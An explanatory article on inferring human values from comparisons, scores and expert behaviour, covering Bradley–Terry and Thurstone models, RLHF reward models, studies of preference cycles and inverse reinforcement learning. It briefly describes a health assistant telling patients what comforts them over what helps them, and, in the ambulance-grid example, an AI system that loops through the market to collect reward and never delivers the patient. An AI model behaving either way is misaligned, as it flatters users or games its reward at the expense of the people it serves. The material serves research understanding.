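# Recovering human value judgements from comparisons and scores

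## What does it mean to recover a value judgement?

Recovering a value judgement means working out, from a person's answers or behaviour, the judgement that produced them. The result is either an order (this is better than that) or a numerical scale. Psychologists and economists have long drawn this kind of inference from questionnaires and purchases. Many AI systems now learn what to do from human judgements. A developer asks people which of two outputs is better, asks them for a mark out of seven, or records what skilled people do, then uses the results to build a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones.

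### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a man writes to a clinic that he has had a headache for three days and asks whether he should worry. Reply A asks about warning signs, such as a stiff neck or blurred vision, and explains when to go to hospital. Reply B reassures him and recommends rest and a painkiller. Reply C lists twenty possible causes, including brain tumours, in no particular order. A doctor thinks A is the best reply and C the worst, and someone who cannot observe her judgement directly wants to find out what it is.

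One way is to show her two replies and ask which is better, which is called a pairwise comparison. AI developers use this format more than any other, partly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert makes this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models (the systems behind chatbots) with human judgements. A comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, so the chosen answer may only be the less incorrect of the two. If the doctor had seen only B and C, she would have chosen B. Some interfaces allow a tie, while others force a choice. Some also ask how much better the winner is, although developers commonly reduce that to a win or loss before training.

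In a ratio comparison, the doctor says how many times as valuable one reply is as another, for example that A is worth one and a half times as much as B. A score is a number on a fixed scale, given to one reply without comparing it with another. On a scale from 1 to 7, she might give A a 6, B a 4 and C a 1. Observed behaviour requires no questions. An observer reads the replies she has sent to past patients, or notes which patients she referred to hospital, and infers her value judgements from those choices.

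OpenAI has done something similar at full scale. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses from its models. In a separate exercise, some physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A different panel then compared these with the models' replies on qualities including accuracy, communication and completeness.

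### What the numbers mean

How much the doctor's 6, 4 and 1 mean depends on the type of scale they belong to. We can identify the type by asking which ways of renumbering them would preserve their meaning.

| Scale | What one can say about the replies | Renumbering that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A is better than B, and B is better than C | Any that keeps the order: 100, 2, 1 |
| Interval | Also: the gap between A and B is two thirds of the gap between B and C | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant: 65, 45, 15 |
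| Ratio | Also: A is worth one and a half times as much as B | Multiplying by a positive number only: 60, 40, 10 |

The difference between knowing the order and knowing interval values matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one way of training a medical chatbot always produces replies like B, while another produces replies like A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C have interval values of 6, 4 and 1, the second method averages 3.5, so the first is better. Raising A's value to 10 leaves the order unchanged but brings the second method's average to 5.5, which makes it the better one, so someone who knows only the order cannot choose between the two methods.

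A ratio scale also needs a zero, which here is a reply worth nothing. That might be a reply that leaves the patient no better or worse off than no reply would, but then a harmful reply has negative value, and "twice as valuable" stops making sense there. Scores may not even form an interval scale. That requires the step from 1 to 2 to mean as much to the doctor as the step from 6 to 7, and the scoring form cannot guarantee this.

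### From judgements to training

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. The rule for chess is short, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody has a comparable rule for scoring replies to worried patients.

Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict human comparisons or scores, and use its predictions as the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, remove its final layer and attach a part that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network so that the reply people preferred tends to get the higher number. They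 usually relate these numbers to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their hidden values.

The full procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good replies written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's outputs and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

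Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour, inferring a reward function from the actions of someone assumed to be pursuing it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes such an algorithm as inverting a model of how that person plans. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests using the method to teach a machine a skill by apprenticeship and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

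Human comparisons are now used alongside other signals. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, and language models can stand in for human judges. But automatic checks work only where an output can be verified objectively, and Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF "remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are highly critical of current practice in *Position*, but they too regard preference data as central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

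Company documents also suggest this, but they don't give proportions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI stated that feedback from more than 260 physicians had "directly informed model training" for its product for hospitals and clinics. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

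The training data in published research can mix human judgements with other kinds of comparison. *RightDiff* (2026), a method for building reward models, used four collections with about 109,000 comparisons in all. One contains choices that people made, with written reasons from professional annotators. Another pairs working programs with copies in which its makers deliberately put bugs. There can also be few human judgements for each prompt. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle sensitive information, the median training prompt had judgements from two annotators.

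### How much has to be recovered

Some purposes require only part of the doctor's judgement. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never find the expert's reward function, but it still performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown function. Skalse and colleagues generalised this into a test of whether data suffice for a given purpose. Suppose R* is the true reward function, f(R*) is the data it produces, and g(R*) is the result we want to compute from R*. The data suffice if every reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R*) also has g(R′) = g(R*). If f is the doctor's ranking of the three replies, the data suffice when g is the choice of the best reply, but not when g is the choice between the steady chatbot and the gamble.

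The least ambitious aim is to predict the doctor's next answer. Developers check this by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the reward model gets right. A good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Annotators are prone to what Lambert calls prefix bias, in which the beginning of a text disproportionately influences the choice, and a reward model that has learned this bias will predict those annotators better. Training against a reward model also pushes the language model towards replies that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, so Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-back comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

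Recovering the order goes beyond predicting what the doctor will say, because the order concerns what she thinks is better. The order is enough for some practical uses, such as best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order leads to the same pick.

RLHF proper also needs the size of the differences. Training trades reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of one reply against another by e^(d/τ), where d is the difference in reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1 and the doctor's numbers are 6 for A and 4 for B, the odds of A against B are multiplied by about seven. If A's number is 10 instead, they are multiplied by about four hundred. The doctor ranks A above B in both cases,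 but the two chatbots would behave quite differently.

The most demanding aim is to recover what the doctor would endorse on reflection. She may pick B at the end of a long day because it sounds kind, then change her mind when a colleague points out that it skips the warning signs. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a health assistant learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment "rather than what helps them over time". Even if we knew the doctor's present ranking perfectly, including its gaps, we would not know the judgement she has yet to make. But we can slow her down before she answers. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required 16 annotators to write down what a query called for, read two reports in full, reread them side by side on four dimensions, and only then choose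 and give a reason. This probably brings their answers closer to a considered view, though it cannot show what any of them would think a month later.

### Where recovery can fail

Between the doctor's judgement and a finished reward function there are five points at which the inference can break.

1. She may have no settled judgement. People answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient. In a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to see what value could lie behind those numbers. A greeting gives a judge very little to work with, of course, and they accept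 that people probably do hold stable preferences where one reply is clearly better.

2. Her answer may not report the judgement she has. She may have skimmed the text, or the form may have forced a choice she would rather not make. She may also have understood the question differently from the person who wrote it. "Helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each of them twice would not expose the problem, since all three could apply their own reading with perfect consistency.

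3. The response model may be wrong. A response model is the assumed link between what a person values and what that person answers or does, and misspecification is the use of one that does not describe how people in fact respond. Suppose the model assumes random slips, while the doctor, when tired, leans towards the shorter reply. The fitted reward function will then count brevity among her values. Ghafouri and colleagues report one sign of such a lean: among annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the link may be arithmetic, though, because a person who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

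4. The data may fit many different values. If the doctor sends every patient with a stiff neck to hospital, she may care about the patients or she may fear complaints, and her referrals look the same either way. More data of the same kind need not help: Skalse and colleagues show that several reward functions can remain compatible with the evidence even when there is no limit to its amount.

5. The pooled result may match no judge. Let one doctor score the three replies 7, 4 and 1, and a colleague score them 1, 4 and 7. The averages are 4, 4 and 4, which describes a person who does not care which reply the patient gets, and neither doctor is that person. Liu and colleagues accordingly put the choice of target ahead of the choice of statistical method: a developer has to decide whether to estimate an average, the values of a subgroup or those of each individual, and then ask whether sparse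 and conflicting comparisons can identify that target at all.

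## When do pairwise choices determine a scale of value?

Suppose the doctor compares replies A and B 100 times, with enough other work in between that she never remembers her last answer, and picks A 75 times. The Bradley–Terry model converts that count into a distance between the two replies on a scale of value.

### From choices to numbers

Give each reply a positive number, its strength, and assume that the odds of choosing one reply over another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the odds are 3 to 1 and the doctor picks A with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Differences are easier to train on than ratios, so let a and b be the natural logarithms of the two strengths. The same assumption then reads:

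P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

These logarithms are the hidden values that a reward model estimates. When two options have equal values, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-valued option a 75% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. Inverting the formula gives the difference in values from the choices. If the doctor picks A with frequency p, then a − b = ln(p/(1 − p)).

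With thousands of replies, most of them seen only once or twice, developers can't do this pair by pair, so they fit all the values together. For each comparison they compute a loss, −ln P(chosen over rejected). If the network gave the chosen reply a 90% chance, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gave it 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Minimising the total loss finds the values that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Each comparison pushes the chosen reply's value up and the rejected reply's value down, in proportion to the probability the network gave to the opposite choice. With only A and B, the pushes balance when the predicted chance is 75%.

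### The size of a difference comes from wavering

The doctor never reports how much better A is. The procedure estimates the difference from how consistently she picks A. If she had picked A 76 times out of 100 instead of 75, the estimate would have risen from 1.10 to 1.15. Going from 99 to 100 would raise it from 4.6 to infinity, because no finite difference makes the probability of picking A exactly 1. Choices that never vary therefore reveal only the order of the options, not the size of the differences between them.

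The software will still print finite numbers for her, because developers stop training after a while or limit the range of values. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the range to keep the arithmetic stable. The size of the gap then depends on the stopping point or the limit, and we learn nothing about the doctor from it.

How consistently a person chooses one reply over another is also a doubtful measure of how much the difference matters to her. She may reject a reply with a spelling mistake every time, though the mistake hardly matters to her, and split 60–40 between two replies that treat a possible emergency differently. If she answers the same questions again when tired and makes more mistakes, the estimated gaps in value between replies all shrink, even though her values haven't changed. Developers rarely show one person the same pair many times,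 so most of the inconsistency in their data comes from disagreement between people and from differences between similar pairs.

The sizes depend, too, on what kind of noise we assume. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that the perceived excellence of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical level, and that people pick whichever item seems better at that moment. If the variation follows a normal curve, independently for each item, then

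S_A − S_B = x_AB × √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here S_A and S_B are the typical levels, σ_A and σ_B measure how much each item varies, and x_AB is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion of choices. The simplest version gives every item the same σ. The Bradley–Terry model is similar, but it assumes the noise in the difference follows a logistic curve, which looks like the normal curve but has heavier tails.

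The table gives the gap that each model would infer, counting the gap behind a 75% choice as 1.

| How often the doctor picks A | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, equal variation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |
| 100% | no finite gap | no finite gap |

When one option is chosen between 60% and 90% of the time, the choice of curve hardly matters, and telling which is right would take a great many comparisons. At 99.9%, the Bradley–Terry gap is more than a third larger than the gap under the other curve. Since RLHF multiplies odds by an exponential of the gap, this difference can affect the finished chatbot.

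Unequal variation causes more trouble. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considered three specimens where B varies half as much again as A, and C half as much again as B. If B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B, people pick B over A 71% of the time, and C over B equally often. Either model with equal noise would give two equal steps. Comparing A with C barely reveals the mistake, because C actually beats A about 84.5% of the time and Bradley–Terry predicts about 86%. Detecting that difference would take several thousand comparisons of the two. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later proposed a criterion for deciding whether a set of data permits the assumption of equal variation.

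### What the comparisons leave open, and what they can contradict

Adding the same constant to every value changes none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between values. Values of 6, 4 and 1 fit exactly as well as 106, 104 and 101. Because the doctor only compares replies to the same question, a different constant could be added for each question without changing the fit. Her choices therefore can't show whether the best reply about headaches is better than the best reply about back pain. This isn't a problem for RLHF, which also chooses among replies to one question at a time.

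The comparisons must also link all the items. If the doctor compares A with B and C with D, but never compares across the two pairs, we can add 10 to both C and D without changing the prediction for either comparison. For the values to be finite, each group must also have won at least once against the other, however we divide the items into two groups. Otherwise, the values of a group that never loses can increase without limit. A reward model partly avoids these problems because it takes the text as input, so what it learns from one pair carries over to pairs that look similar, but this relies on the assumption that similar texts have similar values.

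When comparisons link items in a chain, the odds must multiply along it. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each step has odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A beating C must be 9 to 1, which means A must win 90% of the time.

Suppose the doctor picks A over C only 60% of the time, and that she has compared all three pairs equally often. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so training produces a compromise. By symmetry, the score gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so call each one d. The pushes on A's score cancel when its predicted win shares, P(d) against B and P(2d) against C, add up to the observed shares, 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35, which happens at d ≈ 0.49. The fitted model has A beating B 62% of the time, B beating C 62% and A beating C 73%, none of which match the observations. It reproduces only the total number of comparisons each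 reply won.

Changing the noise curve would not make the model fit. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is further from C than from B, so any model in which a larger gap means a more reliable choice predicts that A beats C more than 75% of the time. Even Thurstone's version with unequal variation cannot go below 75%, because the spread of the A–C difference is never more than the sum of the spreads of the A–B and B–C differences. The doctor's choices in this example therefore don't come from a single scale, but they still give an order, since she usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C.

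### What training finds when the model is wrong

Most statistical work on the Bradley–Terry model assumes that hidden values exist and asks how quickly one can estimate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons alone. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities exactly when one can assign each item a positive number h such that, for every pair compared,

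(how often A wins against B) / (how often B wins against A) = h(A) / h(B)

The hidden values are the logarithms of h. The doctor's choices fail the test, because her choices on the first two pairs imply that h(A)/h(C) is 9, while those on the third imply that it is 1.5.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the condition always holds if, for a given question, the winning replies come from one source and the losing replies come independently from another. The value of a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A developer could produce such data by having a strong language model write all the "chosen" replies and a weak one all the "rejected" replies. The Bradley–Terry model would fit perfectly even though nobody had judged anything, so a good fit is poor evidence that someone holds the values. They also warn that when somebody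 makes one reply of a pair by editing the other, the two are not independent and the model may be misspecified. One of the collections behind RightDiff has pairs of roughly this kind, made by planting bugs in working programs.

The central theorem describes what training does when the condition fails. For each pair, the expected loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the doctor's own inconsistency, which no model can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting the wrong probabilities. Training minimises the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair came up. It therefore finds the nearest Bradley–Terry model, but which model is nearest depends on how the pairs were chosen.

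The effect can be large. If the doctor compares A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the best fit becomes 72%, 72% and 87%. If she compares them ten times as often, it becomes 56%, 56% and 62%. Her tendencies are the same in both cases, but the recovered gap between A and C is 1.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

Collecting more answers does not fix this problem, as Pukdee and colleagues confirmed by simulating two judges with the same nearest Bradley–Terry model, only one of which followed it exactly. After training on 131,072 comparisons from each judge, both fitted models were close to that shared model. Their predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the judge that followed the model exactly and 6.6 for the other.

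Even a judge who fits the model perfectly may be hard to learn from. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in value between two replies, and the estimated order is correct as long as the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how firmly the compared pairs constrain the differences that will matter later. For a plain list of items, it is a standard quantity in graph theory that equals zero when the items split into groups with no comparisons between them. The upper bound on the error grows as connectivity falls. In simulations with 16 items, spacing the values evenly without changing their order made the order easier to learn, especially with few comparisons. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only where the margins were already large.

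They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and tested them all on a fifth set of pairs, from a general-purpose collection called UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (emphasis on safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (emphasis on safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on online forums) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
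| UltraFeedback (general-purpose) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats both safety collections, which fits the theory. But the evidence is slim. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity, the winner was tested on its own kind of data, and the "correct" answers came from another reward model.

When one reply is much better than another, the judge rarely chooses the worse one. This makes the order easy to learn, but gives little information about the size of the difference, which can be inferred only from variation in the judge's choices. A reward model trained on obvious comparisons can therefore learn which reply is better while the data leave the size of the difference almost unconstrained. Accuracy figures don't show this problem because they measure only whether the model gets the order right.

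### Do individual people choose in cycles?

So far the doctor's choices have at least fit a ranking. If she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers could even give the preferred option the higher value in every pair. A majority vote can produce such a cycle even when each voter is perfectly consistent, so a proper test for cycles has to examine each person's choices separately.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in individuals' preferences. He used five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose, from $28.00 at 7 chances in 24 to $22.40 at 11 chances in 24 (in 2007 prices). People might ignore a difference of one chance in 24 between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. But they would notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the likelier win, so their preferences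 would form a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to this pattern, and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people's preferences can be predictably intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to that way of counting. They imagine an academic who meets a student at one of two places, drawn from the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop, and always chooses the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three different buildings, and over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although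 she has a clear ranking on any given day. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices would give all three places the same value, as if she were indifferent between them.

Their own test allows a person's order to change from one moment to the next, but requires a complete order at every moment. For any three items it follows that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The academic passes with a total of exactly 1, and the doctor passes with 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.90. We would see the doctor's figures if she ranked the replies A, B, C on 60% of occasions, C, A, B on 15%, B, C, A on 15% and C, B, A on 10%. Perhaps she cares most about warning signs on most days, about thoroughness on some days and about kindness on others.

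When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people had choice proportions outside the limits, but only one person's were further outside than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, covering an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set in which all the gambles had the same average winnings, and a third with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 sets of choices, 23 lay entirely within the limits and only two fell significantly outside.

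That is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. But both violations came from the same student, who therefore looks more like a real exception than an accident. The test would also miss someone who went round a cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time, because that person would choose every item equally often. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might account for the same data, though they think the simpler explanation is justified. They also report a 2005 reanalysis that favoured Tversky's conclusions, but reply that it left their kind of model out of the comparison. Ranyard and Taylor say in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky too, whereas *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several recent ones that did not reproduce his pattern.

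On balance, stable cycles within one person look rare, at least for simple gambles. This gives only limited support for reward models, which require one fixed set of values. Regenwetter and colleagues defend the claim that people have an order of preference whenever they choose, but their defence allows that order to change between choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend giving people the option to report indifference. Tversky's participants could not say that two gambles seemed equally good, and people who are indifferent but have to choose will pick each about half the time. When choice rates are near 50%, small samples easily produce majority cycles by chance. The recommendation applies directly to AI developers, because many annotation forms still lack that option.

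There still seems to be no comparable experiment in which the same people repeatedly judge the same pairs of AI outputs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but tested the transitivity of language models' judgements, not people's. Much of its human data could not be used for such a test because it comes from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which can't be traced to individual people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation for language models much like the one about the academic, which is that a model may switch between several coherent orders, and pooling its answers produces the cycle.

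*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing human annotators by looking for cycles among triples that each annotator has already compared during ordinary work, which avoids the expense of asking anything twice. This assumes that annotators apply the same criteria throughout. If they are told only to choose the "better" reply, a cycle may mean that an annotator was careless, or that she judged one pair on safety and the next on tone.

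### Models that allow cycles

Some researchers have responded by no longer giving each reply a single number. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each reply a list of coordinates. It computes a score for each pair from their two lists, and the score changes sign when the replies swap places. In the simplest case, we can picture the replies as points on a circle, where each one beats any reply less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced replies then form a cycle in which each beats the next, as in rock, paper, scissors.

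The evidence that human preferences require such a model is weaker than the mathematics behind it. The makers of the cyclic data used to test it took replies that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then built cycles by comparing different pairs on different qualities. No person had made cyclic choices, so success on that data shows only that the model can represent a cycle. Huang and colleagues, who developed a rival model, state that human preferences are often cyclic and cite Tversky's experiment as part of their support. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 studies after 1985 that also took his result as established.

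Huang and colleagues identify a weakness in the General Preference Model. On the circle, no reply can beat all three members of a cycle, because they surround it. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by one reply. Their own model therefore adds a cyclic correction to an ordinary difference in value. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, it beat both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model, by 1.23% in the example they highlight. They emphasise its results on ties, where several answers are equally acceptable, so the improvement may come as much from handling near-equal replies as from modelling cycles in people's judgements.

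The doctor's figures illustrate the split. Converted to differences in value, her choices put A ahead of B by 1.10, B ahead of C by 1.10, and A ahead of C by 0.41. Giving the replies values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 accounts for part of these differences. The rest is a circular preference of 0.6 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Together the two parts reproduce 75%, 75% and 60% exactly, but a fit is expected with three adjustable numbers for three observations. The same percentages also came from a doctor who has a consistent order on each occasion but sometimes changes it, and we cannot tell from her choices which account is correct.

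A model of this kind predicts choices better but no longer assigns a value to each reply, so training needs a goal other than high reward. One approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average. In a pure cycle, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it would produce each of the three replies a third of the time. That is sensible in a game against an opponent, but a model answering patients with headaches is not playing against them. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also find the approach needlessly pessimistic. They propose starting from one reply, moving to another with a probability that favours replies people prefer to the current one, and repeating this step until the distribution of replies settles.

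Koriyama and Liang also prove that both methods give the ordinary RLHF solution when the preferences come from a single set of values. When they nearly do, the first step of either method is close to RLHF with a reply's average advantage over the starting model's replies as the reward. When the preferences are further from a single set of values, that average depends heavily on which replies the starting model produces. Suppose almost all of them are like C. By the doctor's figures, A has an average advantage of 0.41 and B has one of 1.10, so B ranks first, even though she picks A over B three times out of four.

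## Can values be inferred from what experts do?

Making comparisons takes experts time, but their ordinary work already leaves records, such as referrals, prescriptions and routes driven. Inverse reinforcement learning uses records like these, in which people acted when something was at stake. But an action is less direct evidence of a value than an answer to a question is, because it also depends on what the person knew at the time and how she tried to get what she wanted.

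### From a record of actions to a reward function

The method starts from a description of the situation called a Markov decision process, with only the reward function missing. The description lists the states a person can be in, the actions she can take in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. It also includes a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward shrinks for each step she has to wait. Her policy, which is also known, is what she does in each state.

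Suppose an experienced ambulance driver works in a town laid out as a grid of six squares. She moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and the trip ends at the hospital.

| School | Church | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Market | Hospital |

Suppose also that reaching the hospital is worth 10 to her, that nothing else matters to her, and that her discount factor is 0.9. From the station, the route through the market takes two moves and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The route via the school, the church and the park takes four moves and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so she drives through the market. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from the route she takes and inferring how much she values reaching the hospital.

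Inferring values from an expert's actions requires a response model. The simplest assumes that she always takes the best action, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* did in 2000. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition that a reward function must then meet if rewards depend only on her state. In every state, the action she takes must lead to a future worth at least as much, on average, as the future after any other action.

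People make mistakes, so many later methods assume noisy choices. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value if she chooses the best actions afterwards, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to plans. At the station, the two values are 9 and 7.29, so she takes the market road 85% of the time if β is 1 and 97% if β is 2.

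A third common model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for behaving less predictably. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend it with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes would be slightly faster. People with limited planning ability tend to avoid plans that one mistake can ruin, and the bonus roughly captures this.

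With a noisy model, the algorithm can fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded actions most probable.

### Many reward functions fit the same route

The driver goes from the station through the market to the hospital. The table shows four reward functions that make this route at least as good as any other.

| Reward function | Through the market | Round by the school |
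|---|---|---|
| 10 for reaching the hospital | 9 | 7.29 |
| 10 for the hospital, 1 for entering the market | 10 | 7.29 |
| −1 for every move | −1.9 | −3.44 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits any behaviour because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. The original algorithms avoided this solution by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes zero, but it only breaks ties and adds no information about the driver.

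Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If the hospital were worth 20 instead of 10, she would make the same choices in any town. The other differences matter once the town changes. If the road from the market to the hospital closes, a driver who cares only about arriving has two equally good detours of four moves, while one who likes the market will still drive through it. If the town builds a lay-by where she can end her shift without penalty, a driver whose only motive is to avoid driving will park there without delivering the patient.

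Skalse and Abate work out exactly what can't be inferred about values under each response model. Their article brings together several conference papers, including *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the study by Skalse and colleagues that sets out the test for sufficient data described earlier. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, unlimited data determine the ranking of all policies in the town where we watched her. If she always acts optimally, the full set of her optimal actions determines which policies are best but usually reveals little about how the others rank, because she makes no mistakes that would show which errors she considers minor.

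Even under the noisy models, two kinds of change to the reward function never show in her behaviour. One is potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts reward for leaving it, in amounts that cancel after discounting. For example, suppose she gets 450 for entering the market and loses 500 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 450, so the route to the hospital is still worth 9. But an AI system that uses the same reward function with a discount factor of 0.89 gains 5 from each visit to the market. It drives in and out of the market for ever, which is worth about 24, instead of going to the hospital, which is worth about 14. With a discount factor of 0.95, the system loses 25 on each visit, so it takes the long way round.

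The other hidden change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a doctor prescribes a treatment that works for nine in ten patients at her clinic. She may value each prescription at 9 whatever happens, or value each cure at 10 and each failure at 0. Both average 9, so she would prescribe the same treatment either way. At another clinic, where the treatment works for half the patients, the first reward function still averages 9 but the second averages 5. If an alternative treatment is worth 7 at both clinics, she would switch to it at the other clinic only under the second reward function.

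Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of behaviour from one setting guarantees the right policy in another if the transition probabilities differ at all, or if the discount factor differs and her actions have any effect on what happens next. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the new setting it can reach 1, however small the change. This is a worst-case result, and an algorithm that favours small, simple rewards would be unlikely to infer 450 and −500 for the market. However, that preference is an assumption of the algorithm, which the data do not confirm.

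### Behaviour mixes wanting with planning

So far we have assumed that we know how the driver plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

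Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces the driving we saw. One such planner ignores R and always drives that way. Here are four explanations of the same driver.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the hospital | Sensibly, with human failings |
| To stay away from the hospital | By choosing what a sensible person with the opposite aim would choose |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits |
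| To make precisely the moves she makes | By taking whatever pays at once |

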